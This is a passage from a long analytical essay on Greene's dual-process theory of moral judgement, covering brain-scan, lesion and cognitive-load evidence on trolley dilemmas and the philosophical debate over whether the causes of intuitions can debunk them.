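Even if the regions divided neatly into emotional and rational ones, some results would be hard to reconcile with the simple version of the theory. One is the extra activity in the posterior cingulate during utilitarian answers. Berker thinks this result complicates the theory without refuting it. He also objects that Greene's only evidence for the contrast between currency-like and alarm-like feelings is Greene's own experience of thinking about the cases.

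Schaich Borg, Hynes and colleagues (2006), in *Consequences, Action, and Intention as Factors in Moral Judgments*, tried to separate features that Greene's dilemmas had mixed together. They scanned 24 people as they read 24 scenarios about harm to people and 12 about damage to valued possessions. The scenarios varied in whether the options differed in the number harmed, whether the choice was between acting and doing nothing, whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and whether the language was colourful or plain. In one scenario, a machine will shoot three people unless the participant presses a button that makes it shoot three others instead.

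That scenario isolates the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, because three people die either way. Such scenarios produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex than similar choices about possessions did, and less in regions the researchers linked to emotion. Scenarios in which harm was a means to an end produced roughly the opposite pattern. Schaich Borg and colleagues concluded that some deontological responses come from reasoning and others from emotion.

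Their brain evidence depends on reverse inference as much as Greene's does, but what their participants said supports their view. After the scan, nearly all of them could explain that they had treated acting as worse than not acting, while many were baffled by their reactions to harm used as a means. Cushman and colleagues had found the same contrast online. Some deontological judgements therefore seem to rest on a principle that people consciously hold.

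The statistics are weaker. Schaich Borg and colleagues analysed the brain in cubes 3 millimetres on each side, and an adult brain contains roughly 50,000 of these. They counted a group of at least ten cubes as a result if each passed the 5% threshold for significance, and did not correct for the number of tests across the whole brain. If the conditions made no difference anywhere, about 2,500 cubes would still pass by chance, and these would tend to form clusters because the researchers had blurred the images over 10 millimetres. They justified their approach by saying that they had expected these regions. But they had expected the action scenarios to engage emotional regions, and found the reverse. The main prefrontal cluster contained 491 cubes, so it is harder to dismiss as chance than the smallest ones.

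### What nine people can show

The early scanning studies were small, with nine participants in each of the 2001 experiments, 41 in the enlarged 2004 sample, and 24 in the study by Schaich Borg and colleagues. In a simple comparison between two conditions, a difference must be at least *t*/√*n* standard deviations to count as significant, where *n* is the number of participants and *t* comes from a standard table.

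| Participants | *t* | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.31 | 0.77 |
| 24 | 2.07 | 0.42 |
| 41 | 2.02 | 0.32 |

If the true difference in some region is 0.4 standard deviations, an experiment with nine people would detect it only about one time in five, and the measured difference would then be almost twice the true one. A second team that repeated the experiment would probably miss the effect, even though it is real. The result of a small scanning study is therefore only weak evidence about whether an effect exists, and so is a failure to repeat it.

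The findings are only partly consistent across studies. The same emotion-linked regions appeared in both 2001 experiments, but amygdala activity appeared only in the larger 2004 sample. Schaich Borg and colleagues found no difference in the posterior cingulate, despite using disturbing scenarios. They suggest that this region may have responded in Greene's studies because his personal dilemmas often involved relatives or close friends. Scanning more people would not settle that question, because they would all read the same unrepresentative stories. Researchers also need many dilemmas in which the victim's relationship to the participant varies independently of how the victim dies.

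### Patients with damaged emotions

Unlike scans, studies of brain damage can show that a region contributes to a judgement rather than merely being active at the same time. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain. People with this damage often lack the feelings that normally guide decisions. In hard personal dilemmas, the patients accepted the sacrifice more often than people without this damage.

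Ciaramelli and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2007, and in some studies such patients have given up to five times as many utilitarian answers as other people. Mendez, Anderson and Shapira had already found that patients with frontotemporal dementia, which blunts emotion, were unusually likely to approve of pushing the stranger. Healthy people made more deontological judgements after taking citalopram, which makes people more emotionally reactive in the short term, and fewer after taking the anti-anxiety drug lorazepam.

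Moll and de Oliveira-Souza disputed what the patients show. The damage in Koenigs's patients extended into a part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex that Greene had linked to utilitarian answers in his brain scans. If that part is needed for utilitarian judgement, the patients should have given fewer utilitarian answers. Greene replied that control is needed only when there is a strong emotion to overcome, and that the patients could still reason with the undamaged part of the region. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza answered that he had no evidence that the parts of the region have these separate roles. Greene's reply is coherent, but it means he could have explained a decrease in utilitarian answers almost as easily as an increase.

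The patients also differ from other people in ways that a weaker aversion to violence doesn't obviously explain. They are unusually lenient towards people who try to harm someone and fail, so they may judge acts more by results and less by intentions. That alone would make pushing seem more acceptable. In a bargaining game, they are more likely than others to turn down an unfair share of money and get nothing, which doesn't suggest a lack of emotion. Shenhav and Greene's scans suggest that the damaged region combines emotional reactions with other considerations to reach an overall verdict, so damage to it could change how people weigh their emotions without removing them.

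The results are also harder to interpret because Koenigs and colleagues asked patients whether they would perform each act, and answers to that question reflect moral norms less than answers about whether the act is acceptable. Berker adds that many people with this kind of brain damage make disastrous decisions in their own lives, so they are odd models for anyone who wants to improve moral judgement.

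Even so, studies of different kinds of brain damage and different drugs are unlikely to share all these complications, and together they provide the best support for the claim that emotion contributes to refusals. They provide much weaker support for the claim that utilitarian answers come from slow reasoning. If emotion stops someone from pushing, removing it could lead them to push even if the process that favours pushing is just as quick.

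### Interfering with deliberation

A direct way to test that second claim is to make deliberation harder and see whether people give fewer utilitarian answers. When Greene's team did this in 2008 by adding a second task, utilitarian answers became slower but not less common. The team suggested that people had persisted despite the interference. Roskies and Sinnott-Armstrong replied that this explanation makes sense only if people knew in advance that they wanted to reach a utilitarian answer.

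Later experiments gave conflicting results. Suter and Hertwig (2011) found that time pressure made people less likely to accept the sacrifice in hard personal dilemmas. Tinghög and colleagues (2016) tested more than 1,400 participants and found that neither time pressure nor a second task had any effect. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) found that a demanding memory task made people less willing to kill one person to save five, but no less willing to kill one to save 500. They concluded that utilitarian judgements take little effort when the benefit is overwhelming. But the number of lives made a difference only when people were under load or time pressure, which is strange if people need spare mental capacity to consider consequences.

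A 2024 meta-analysis combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Researchers had used four methods to vary how much people deliberated. They gave people a second task, such as remembering a pattern of dots, tired or stressed them beforehand, for instance by depriving them of sleep, told them to think carefully or go with their gut, or controlled how long they had to answer. The table gives the average difference between groups in standard deviations. A positive number means that people who could deliberate more gave more utilitarian answers, as Greene predicts.

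| Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 68 | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Personal dilemmas only | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Hard personal dilemmas only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Process dissociation (effect on *U*) | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Evidence that the method worked | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Corrected for publication bias | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |

The overall effect, 0.06, narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). On a question that divides people evenly, an effect of that size is roughly the difference between 51% and 49%, and even the top of the interval, 0.12, is only about 52% against 48%. Restricting the analysis to hard personal dilemmas, which Greene had said are the right ones for testing his theory, did not strengthen the result. Using process dissociation to separate concern for consequences from aversion to harm gave a slightly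 larger effect, but it was still not significant.

Defenders of the theory could point to the significant effect in studies that included a check that their method worked. But this effect was small, did not differ significantly from the effect in the other studies, and was one of many subgroup results, some of which would be significant by chance. The most common check compared response times, but people can take longer without reasoning more. Results varied a good deal between studies, so deliberation may matter in particular circumstances. If the methods were too weak to change how people think, the experiments don't count against Greene's theory, but they can't support it either.

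### Fast utilitarian answers

The psychologist Wim De Neys thinks that utilitarian answers often need no deliberation. In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (2020), he also warns against assuming that utilitarian judgements are correct because they come from slow thinking. Psychologists who study logic and probability often associate slow thinking with right answers, and he disputes that link too.

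Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, then to think and answer again. About 74% of the pairs of answers were utilitarian both times, 11% changed from deontological to utilitarian, and 10% were deontological both times. So about 87% of the final utilitarian answers, 74 / (74 + 11), had been utilitarian from the start. The experiment shows that people rarely need extra time to reach a utilitarian answer, but they may still need effort, because they may have compared the numbers of deaths while reading the story, before anyone asked for an answer.

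Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, looked for signs of quick utilitarian thinking in people who gave deontological answers. Participants read some ordinary dilemmas and some reversed ones, in which they could save one person by killing five. Concern for consequences and respect for duty both favour refusing in the reversed version. If people who refuse to kill one to save five never consider the benefit, they should be equally confident in both versions. Some participants also had to remember a complicated pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid, which should interfere with deliberation. Three models give different predictions about people who refuse:

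| Model | Less confident in ordinary dilemmas? | Effect of the memory task |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition first, then optional reasoning | No | None |
| Intuition and reasoning together from the start | Yes | Less difference in confidence |
| Two competing intuitions | Yes | None |

In all three of their studies, ordinary dilemmas made people less confident or seemed harder to them, and the memory task did not reduce this difference. Białek and De Neys concluded that people have a utilitarian intuition as well as a deontological one. Experiments that tracked the path of a computer mouse also suggest that people are drawn to both answers. Whichever answer people chose, they tended to move the mouse towards the other one on the way. These results fit badly with the model in which people stop at their first reaction without noticing a conflict, which would have explained why utilitarian answers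 are slow. The evidence for a second intuition is less secure, because remembering the dots may have left people with enough spare capacity to notice that five is more than one.

Careful thought can also favour deontological answers. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports three experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. They asked some people to think about the reasons for their choices and others to rely on intuition, then analysed the answers with the CNI model. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences in only one. The researchers didn't control which reasons people thought about, and people who expect to justify a choice may prefer one that follows a familiar rule. Still, if deontological answers came mainly from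 unreflective emotion, thinking about reasons should not have consistently strengthened the influence of norms.

### Whether any result could refute the theory

Quinlan and Cohen argue that the theory can't be falsified, and challenge its defenders to name a result that would refute it. They give several examples of explanations that came after the data. When an emotion-linked region was more active during utilitarian answers, Greene's team said that the division between emotion and cognition had been too crude. When a 2010 study linked people's utilitarian tendencies to the orbitofrontal cortex instead of the dorsolateral regions the theory emphasised, the researchers offered several new interpretations.

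Greene had argued that vivid mental images encourage deontological answers. People need the hippocampus to imagine scenes in detail, so patients with damage to it might be expected to give more utilitarian answers than other people. McCormick and colleagues (2016) found that they gave fewer. Greene later proposed that patients who can't fully imagine the situation rely more on their feelings about the type of act. This may be true, but his theory did not predict it, and another team found no difference between such patients and other people.

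The charge that Greene's theory is unfalsifiable is too strong if taken literally, because he made definite predictions about response times and cognitive load, and the one about response times failed in his own data. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he gives up a central part of the theory, accepting De Neys's case that the competing processes are not fast and slow. He still holds that dilemmas engage distinct processes that produce conflicting emotional and rational responses, relying mainly on studies of brain damage. The revised theory is harder to test because its defenders can no longer use speed to tell the processes apart and have not yet said precisely what would replace it.

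The psychologists Jeffrey Sherman and Samuel Klein make a similar complaint about De Neys's proposal. They argue that his changes to the usual two-system framework raise their own questions about simplicity and falsifiability. They want researchers to test which features each process has instead of assuming that the features come in two bundles.

Cushman and Crockett have each suggested a more specific version of Greene's theory, based on research into learning. One system assigns value directly to types of action, based on past experience. Pushing people has usually led to punishment or distress, so pushing feels wrong even when it would save lives. The other system predicts an action's outcome and assigns value to that. This explains how someone could object to an act "in itself" and still see that it would have the best result. It can also be tested, since an aversion learned from experience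 should be weaker for harmful acts that a person has never seen or done. Quinlan and Cohen complain that this version doesn't specify when each system is active or how the two interact.

They prefer a theory with one process, psychological value theory, which holds that people compare how much they value each option and gather evidence until it favours one of them strongly enough. When the values are close, people answer slowly and inconsistently. According to the theory, people refuse to push the stranger because the situation biases them towards doing nothing. Cohen and colleagues have stated the theory mathematically, and report that it accounts for more than 90% of the variation in choices and response times. Its numerical predictions make it easier to refute than Greene's theory. But someone still has to explain why using muscular force produces a stronger bias than opening a trap door.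 If the explanation is that the thought of pushing a man is upsetting, the single process includes much of what Greene meant by an emotional response.

### What a scan can add to an answer

A scan is most useful when two explanations of the same answer predict different brain activity. Suppose one psychologist thinks people refuse to push because the act upsets them, and another thinks they are applying a rule. To test this, researchers first need to know what activity each process produces. Shenhav and Greene made a start by asking people, in separate tasks, to report their emotional reactions, to judge only which option had the better results, or to say what was right all things considered. Researchers can then check whether activity during an ordinary moral judgement is more like activity during the emotional task or the task of comparing results. This is safer than inferring the process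 from what a brain region is usually associated with. Researchers would also have to state in advance which regions they expected to differ, and test enough people and dilemmas to detect the difference.

Brain and timing data could show how a group of people tends to reach a judgement, but the signal from one person's response to one dilemma is too noisy to show how that person reached theirs. The data also can't replace asking people what they decided. Schaich Borg and colleagues repeatedly looked for a relationship between brain activity and people's decisions, and found none that was statistically significant. People were no more likely to call the act wrong in scenarios that produced more activity in emotion-linked regions.

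## Whether the cause of an intuition can show that it is mistaken

Even if better scans and larger experiments removed every doubt about Greene's dual-process theory, people who refuse to push the stranger could still ask why the cause of their judgement should change their minds. A belief can have an unflattering cause and still be true. Someone who thinks a bridge is unsafe only because they are afraid of heights may be right.

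Berker argues that the brain data give these people no reason to reconsider. He claims that any argument from the data to a moral conclusion either contains a bad inference or depends on a moral judgement about which features of an act matter. In the second case, the judgement supports the conclusion without any help from the scans. Berker defends this claim by examining four arguments that readers might find in Greene and Singer, based on emotion, mental shortcuts, evolution and morally irrelevant factors.

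### Emotion, shortcuts and evolution

The simplest argument, from emotion, is that emotion drives deontological intuitions and reasoning drives utilitarian ones, so only the utilitarian ones deserve any weight. This argument needs a further premise, that emotion is a worse guide to morality than reasoning. Many philosophers believe instead that emotions help people notice what matters. Indignation, for example, can alert someone to an injustice before they can say what is unjust. These philosophers may be wrong, but showing that requires an argument. If utilitarian answers also involve emotion, as one of Greene's own scanning results suggested, the premise would count against them too.

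A more careful version of the argument is based on heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that produce quick answers from little information. Emotional responses often rely on heuristics outside ethics, and heuristics often go wrong, so deontological intuitions may be unreliable as well. But psychologists can tell when a heuristic for judging probabilities goes wrong by comparing its answer with the calculated one. People don't agree on the right answers about killing one person to save five, so intuitions about such cases can't be checked this way. Some heuristics are also perfectly reliable. For example, you can tell whether a number is divisible by three by checking whether the sum of its digits is. Berker adds that people who give utilitarian answers probably use heuristics too, since they are unlikely to work out all the consequences of killing someone.

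In his reply, Greene agrees that these arguments fail as deductions. He thinks the connection is probabilistic, with judgements from emotional or heuristic processes more likely to go wrong in certain circumstances. That is reasonable, but he then has to show which circumstances those are.

According to Freiman's *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, the thought behind the evolutionary argument is that our intuitions respond to what was adaptive and not to what is moral. The argument works only if a capacity can't do both. Eyesight, for example, is adaptive largely because it shows people what is there. Berker points out that our abilities in mathematics and science presumably have an evolutionary basis too, and anyone who argues from experiments has to trust those abilities. The philosophers Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have tried to show that morality is different, because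 moral judgements could have helped our ancestors to reproduce whether or not they were true. But their conclusions don't favour utilitarianism, since Joyce concludes that all moral judgements are unjustified, and Street concludes that all value judgements would be unjustified if certain realist theories of value were correct.

Greene thinks the origin of an intuition can still matter in particular cases. His example is a half-brother and half-sister who met as adults and fell in love. Suppose that both have been sterilised. Many people would still feel that their relationship is wrong. Greene reasons as follows:

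1. Empirical: People feel an aversion to incest because it helped their ancestors to avoid having children with genetic diseases.
2. Empirical: This couple will not have children, and their relationship does no other harm.
3. Moral: Harm that a kind of behaviour caused in the past doesn't make it wrong where it no longer causes such harm.
4. Conclusion: Unless someone can offer a reason that doesn't rest on the aversion, there is no reason to think the relationship is wrong.

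Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, objects that the evolutionary premise makes no difference to the conclusion. If there is a good reason to condemn all incest, such as the damage it does to families, the origin of the aversion doesn't weaken that reason. If there is no good reason, people should stop condemning it, and the evolutionary premise isn't needed to show this.

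Lott's objection works if an intuition provides no evidence until someone supports it with a reason, but it works less well if, as Huemer believes, people may trust how things seem until they have a reason to doubt it. On Huemer's view, the feeling that the couple are doing wrong is itself some evidence that they are. Learning that people would have this feeling whether or not sterile couples did anything wrong would remove that evidence. Philosophers who use unsupported intuitions as evidence against utilitarianism therefore can't dismiss questions about where those intuitions come from.

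### Factors that everyone agrees are irrelevant

On Berker's reading, Greene and Singer mainly argue that deontological judgements respond to whether a harm is "personal", which makes no moral difference. He agrees that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills with their bare hands or from a distance. But this is a moral judgement, and we can't learn it from a brain scan. Once we accept it, Berker says, we can delete the word "emotional" from the argument without weakening it. The argument would be just as strong if a single mental process produced every moral judgement.

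Greene replies that Berker conflates two claims. The argument does depend on a moral judgement that science can't supply, but it doesn't follow that the science contributes nothing. An experiment can reveal that people's judgements depend on a factor that everyone already considers irrelevant. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) imagines a friend who phones from beside the tracks to ask for moral advice. You probably wouldn't answer that it depends on whether your friend would have to push the man or could use a switch, yet you might not have known before the experiment that your own judgement depended on this.

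This reply succeeds against the claim that experiments have no bearing on ethics. Lott also grants that it matters if people's judgements depend on factors they themselves consider irrelevant. But the experiment in question was a questionnaire, and Greene accepts that his argument doesn't need neuroscience, so Berker's narrower point about scans still holds.

### Pushing and the trap door

In the experiment on personal force, 33% of participants accepted pushing the workman with a pole, and 59% accepted dropping him through a trap door with a nearby switch. In both versions Joe stands near the workman, doesn't touch him and uses the workman's body to stop the trolley. If personal force is morally irrelevant and nothing else distinguishes the acts, then either both are acceptable or neither is.

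| | Wrong about the pole | Wrong about the trap door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| If both acts are acceptable | 67% | 41% | 54% |
| If neither act is acceptable | 33% | 59% | 46% |

Either way, roughly half of the participants are mistaken. The result shows that some people's standards are inconsistent, but they could become consistent by accepting both acts or by rejecting both. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell made this point in *On the Normative Significance of Experimental Moral Psychology* (2012), arguing that Greene's research, if accurate, undermines attempts to justify different verdicts on the trolley cases but doesn't discredit deontology. Similarly, if a teacher discovers that she gave the same essay a B when it was typed and a C when it was handwritten, she knows that at least one mark is wrong, but she has to reread the essay to find out which.

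Greene blames the automatic response, since people who only count lives treat the pole and the trap door alike. Even if he is right, that response could be too strong in the pole case or too weak in the trap door case. A deontologist could say it is too weak, because pushing a man makes it obvious that Joe is using him, while the trap door makes this easier to overlook.

Ignoring personal force is also very weak support for a moral principle. A rule against using anyone's death as a means ignores it, and so does a rule of always saving the tallest person. Berker adds that a way of judging can fail by leaving out something that matters. Many deontologists object that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons, meaning that the five people's gain doesn't compensate the one who dies. If they are right, counting lives is unreliable for a reason that comparing cases with poles and trap doors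 could not reveal.

Greene has other evidence that utilitarian judgements go against intuition. Before giving people some moral dilemmas, he and Joe Paxton gave them maths problems in which the obvious answer is wrong. Their answers to the dilemmas were then more utilitarian. This suggests that people give more utilitarian answers when they have just learned to distrust their first reactions. It doesn't show whether they ought to distrust those reactions in ethics, which is the question Greene set out to answer.

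The comparison also depends on personal force being the only difference that could matter. On the study's nine-point scale, the average acceptability was 3.89 for pushing by hand, 4.15 for the pole, 5.14 for the nearby trap door and 5.02 for the distant one. In a companion experiment, the loop case scored nearly 5.9. Joe uses no personal force in the loop case or the trap-door cases, and the victim's body stops the trolley in all of them, so something else must make the trap doors seem worse than the loop. Greene and colleagues suggest that dropping the man onto the track is a further deliberate harm. Personal force can't explain why 37% of participants rejected even the distant trap door.

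Berker lists ways of getting the man off the bridge that the researchers didn't test. Joe could threaten him with a knife, threaten his family or trick him into stepping backwards. If people objected to these as strongly as to pushing, personal force would be only part of what troubles them. Greene answers that such cases would not contradict him, because he claims only that personal force has an effect. By 2016 he was describing the theory as incomplete, partly because people also recoil from firing a fake gun at someone.

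Participants may also have imagined the man fighting back. Greene and colleagues adjusted for how well people expected the plan to turn out, but they didn't ask specifically about a struggle, and they acknowledge that personal force might be a proxy for the chance that agent and victim react to each other. Greene is confident that any remaining difference between the pole and the trap door would also be morally irrelevant, and he is probably right about those two cases.

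It is much harder to say the same about the footbridge and switch cases. Berker accuses Greene of a "shell game". Greene originally defined a personal dilemma as one that involves, among other things, creating a new threat to someone rather than deflecting an existing one. But when he argued that the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas was irrelevant, he spoke of harm that was "up close and personal". Almost everyone agrees that closeness doesn't matter, but many philosophers think it matters whether someone creates a threat.

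Many also think it matters whether a death is a means or a side effect. Greene suspects that this distinction reflects the limits of our minds, but Lott replies that philosophers have given reasons for it. Warren Quinn argued that harming people as a means treats them as material for a plan, which violates an ideal of community among equals. Ralph Wedgwood argues that people are more closely involved in the results they intend than in those they merely foresee, so they have stronger reasons against intending bad ones. These arguments may fail, but a psychological account of how people represent actions doesn't refute them.

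### What a scan might still contribute

Berker allows that neuroscience could help indirectly, by suggesting where to look. Suppose a brain region is active when people consider cases like the footbridge case, and people also use that region outside ethics to tell intended actions from accidental ones. Researchers would then have a reason to test whether intention explains the moral judgements. Once they knew, they would still have to ask whether intention matters morally, and they couldn't answer that from the scan.

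Berker also imagines the most favourable discovery possible, a brain region that is active both when people make a particular blatant error in logic and when they have a certain moral intuition. If the intuition turned out to rest on the same confusion, people should give it up, but their reason would be the confusion rather than the shared brain region. If they found no such connection, Berker would keep trusting the intuition. He asks whether anyone would start killing babies because the intuition against infanticide shared a brain region with a logical fallacy.

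That example is persuasive partly because nearly everyone is sure about infanticide. When people are less certain of a judgement, they can have good reason to doubt it before they find a mistake. A pilot who fails a breath test should distrust her calculations even if she can't see anything wrong with them. A brain scan could in principle provide a similar reason for doubt, but only if researchers had shown that the brain state it detects accompanies mistakes in moral judgement. To show that, they would need to know which moral judgements are mistaken.

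### The argument about unfamiliar problems

Greene's argument about unfamiliar problems is meant to avoid this difficulty, because it doesn't require anyone to say which moral answers are correct. He says it would be a "cognitive miracle" if automatic responses, which depend on trial and error, handled new problems well. In the 2014 version, as Lott sets it out, a problem is unfamiliar if people lack adequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience of it. For Greene, one sign of this is that the problem arose from recent cultural developments, and another is that people disagree about what to do without disagreeing about the non-moral facts. He counts both the switch case and the footbridge case as unfamiliar.

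The argument depends heavily on how unfamiliarity is defined, and Dale (2020) criticizes that definition in a separate critique, *Neurons and normativity*. One difficulty is that a case can combine familiar and unfamiliar elements. Almost nobody has stopped a trolley with a human body, but people have had a very long time to learn about violence against innocent people. Which element matters depends on what the automatic response was trained to detect, and psychologists don't yet know what that is.

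Disagreement is also a poor sign of novelty. People have argued for thousands of years about when to go to war and how severely to punish criminals, often while agreeing about the facts. By Greene's test, these questions would be unfamiliar. He could reply that long disagreement shows that trial and error hasn't produced a good answer, but then "unfamiliar" would mean something closer to "unsolved".

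Even where automatic responses are likely to fail, someone has to show that conscious reasoning would do better. A photographer who switches to manual mode can see whether the picture has improved, but a person reasoning about the footbridge case gets no such feedback. They also need a starting premise, such as that five deaths are worse than one. This premise may well be true, but cost-benefit reasoning can't establish it, because such reasoning assumes it.

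This leaves the modest conclusion that people should be less confident in their immediate reactions to problems unlike any they have met before, and should look harder for reasons. A deontologist who has examined Quinn's or Wedgwood's arguments can accept this advice and still refuse to push.

### Whether evolution also threatens utilitarianism

The beliefs that support utilitarianism have causes too. Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) splits such arguments into a causal premise, that evolution explains a belief, and an epistemic premise, that evolution doesn't track the truth about such matters. If both premises hold, the belief is unjustified. But they seem to apply just as well to the belief that suffering is bad, since natural selection would favour animals that avoid pain and people who think pain worth avoiding. Utilitarians who gave up that belief could still say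 that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, but they would lose one of their main reasons for thinking that some lives go worse than others.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer answered in 2012, in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason*, that at least one utilitarian principle, universal benevolence, escapes this argument. The principle, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered self-evident, is that people should give the good of any other individual as much weight as their own. Natural selection should favour people who put themselves, their children and their allies first, so it is hard to see how it could have favoured a belief in helping strangers equally. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people reach the principle through reason. The capacity to reason evolved because it was useful, but it also lets people discover things that were of no use to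 their ancestors, as in advanced mathematics.

They say an intuition is most trustworthy if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently agree, and if there is no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or some other process that doesn't track truth. They don't treat the lack of an evolutionary explanation as sufficient by itself. Universal benevolence may not meet the last two conditions. Many careful thinkers reject it because they believe parents owe more to their own children. And people might have reached it by extending an evolved concern for relatives and neighbours to everybody, in which case evolution supplied its starting point.

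Kahane replied in 2014 with a dilemma of his own. Universal benevolence requires people to weigh everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit partiality towards one's children, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad. If the belief about suffering can be defended, supporters of partiality can try the same defence. A utilitarian might say that anyone in pain knows directly that it is bad, and that parents have no comparable experience of a duty to their own children. That would be a real difference, but some parents would say they do have such an experience, and the evolutionary argument can't settle who is right.

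### A regress of moral judgements

Someone who discredits an intuition by pointing to its cause has to judge that the cause has no connection with moral truth. Regina Rini argues in *Debunking Debunking* (2016) that this judgement is open to the same challenge. Suppose Greene says that an intuition is unreliable because it responds to personal force, which he judges irrelevant. That judgement also came from some psychological process, whose reliability we can question. Any answer will involve another moral judgement, which has its own cause. Rini thinks that people who make such arguments have no right to stop the questions at a convenient point, since they were the ones who demanded respectable origins. Berker similarly joked about whether scientists should scan people who are judging which factors are relevant, and then scan people who are judging those judgements.

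The regress defeats the view that no moral judgement deserves trust until psychologists have examined its origin. It is less serious for the view that we need a specific reason to doubt a judgement. We have such a reason to doubt judgements that change when a pole replaces a trap door, but nobody has yet produced a comparable reason to doubt that personal force is irrelevant. If someone does, the argument will have to be reconsidered.

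An appeal to consistency, like Kumar and Campbell's, also does not require proof that personal force is irrelevant. It is enough that the person whose judgement is in question thinks so, because their judgement then conflicts with their own standards, wherever those standards come from. But someone who sincerely believes that muscular force makes a killing worse can accept the experimental results without changing their judgement.

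### Railton's defence of trained intuition

Peter Railton argues in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014) that automatic responses are less rigid than Greene's comparison with a camera suggests. Drawing on research into learning, he argues that emotion belongs to a flexible system that estimates the risks and benefits of a situation and corrects itself when things turn out better or worse than expected. An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before she can say why, because years of practice have made her sensitive to small signs. Her unease is automatic and emotional, but it responds to good reasons for concern, and Railton thinks moral intuitions can work the same way.

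Railton tried new trolley cases in informal polls of his students. In one, a person could stop a trolley by beckoning to a man, who would then step into its path. In another, a person on a bus could push a passenger onto a suicide bomber to smother the explosion. Most students rejected the beckoning, though it involves no personal force, and most accepted the push. Railton suggests that their intuitions reflect a sense of what kind of person would do such a thing and whether others could trust that person. Classroom polls are weak evidence, and the cases differ in many ways, but the results count against the idea that people simply recoil from muscular force. It is less clear that the students' sense of character is a guide to what is permissible, since a callous person can do the right thing.

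Greene replied to Railton in 2017 that moral intuitions are reasonably good guides to the give-and-take of everyday life within a group, but he is more doubtful about them in conflicts between groups with different values. Greene and Railton agree that experience can train intuitions, and disagree mainly about how far the training carries over to other situations. Greene favours Cushman and Crockett's theory, which implies that learned aversions to kinds of action are generally sensible but sometimes badly wrong. If Railton is right, these aversions should adjust more readily to the details of each case.

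### What could count in an intuition's favour

McDonald and colleagues point out that experiments can show that a process is unreliable to the extent that moral judgements respond to factors both sides consider irrelevant. But experiments can't show that a moral belief is justified or that the process behind it is reliable, because those claims are normative, not scientific.

This contrast is a little too sharp, because the negative verdict also needs a moral premise, namely that the factor is irrelevant. If researchers may assume that, they could also assume that intention matters and show that people's judgements respond to it. Greene describes this possibility in *Solving the Trolley Problem*. If the features that drive our judgements turned out to be ones that we think ought to drive them, we could turn the psychological description into a moral principle.

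Discrediting a moral judgement is easier than vindicating it. Showing that one irrelevant factor influenced the judgement is enough to show that something has gone wrong. To show that people judge well, researchers would have to establish that people notice every relevant feature, give each its proper weight and ignore everything else. Researchers would need a nearly complete moral theory to do this, and if they had one, they would hardly need the intuitions.

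Findings about stability could still offer limited support for an intuition. If someone's judgement stays the same when the order and wording change, and after a week's delay, they have one less reason to distrust it. How much more confident they should be depends on whether true intuitions are more stable than false ones. Suppose someone thinks an intuition is as likely to be true as false, and that 90% of true intuitions and 80% of false ones are stable. Learning that the intuition is stable raises the probability that it is true to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If only 30% of false intuitions were stable, the probability would rise to 75%. Nobody knows the real figures, because finding them would require knowing which intuitions are true.

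Agreement on a moral judgment is stronger evidence when people reach it independently. If Buddhists, Kantians and utilitarians all condemn cruelty despite starting from different assumptions, their agreement is less likely to come from a local prejudice, though it may still come from an evolved one.

How a person learned an intuition could matter most, because it can explain why the intuition would be right. The nurse's unease deserves attention because she found out whether patients got better or worse. A parent who has often seen how humiliation affects children may be similarly well placed to judge that a punishment is cruel. But this assumes that a child's distress is the right thing to learn from. A slaveholder's son whose family praised him for punishing disobedience also had years of practice and constant correction, and could have become quick and consistent at recognising what his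 family called insolence.
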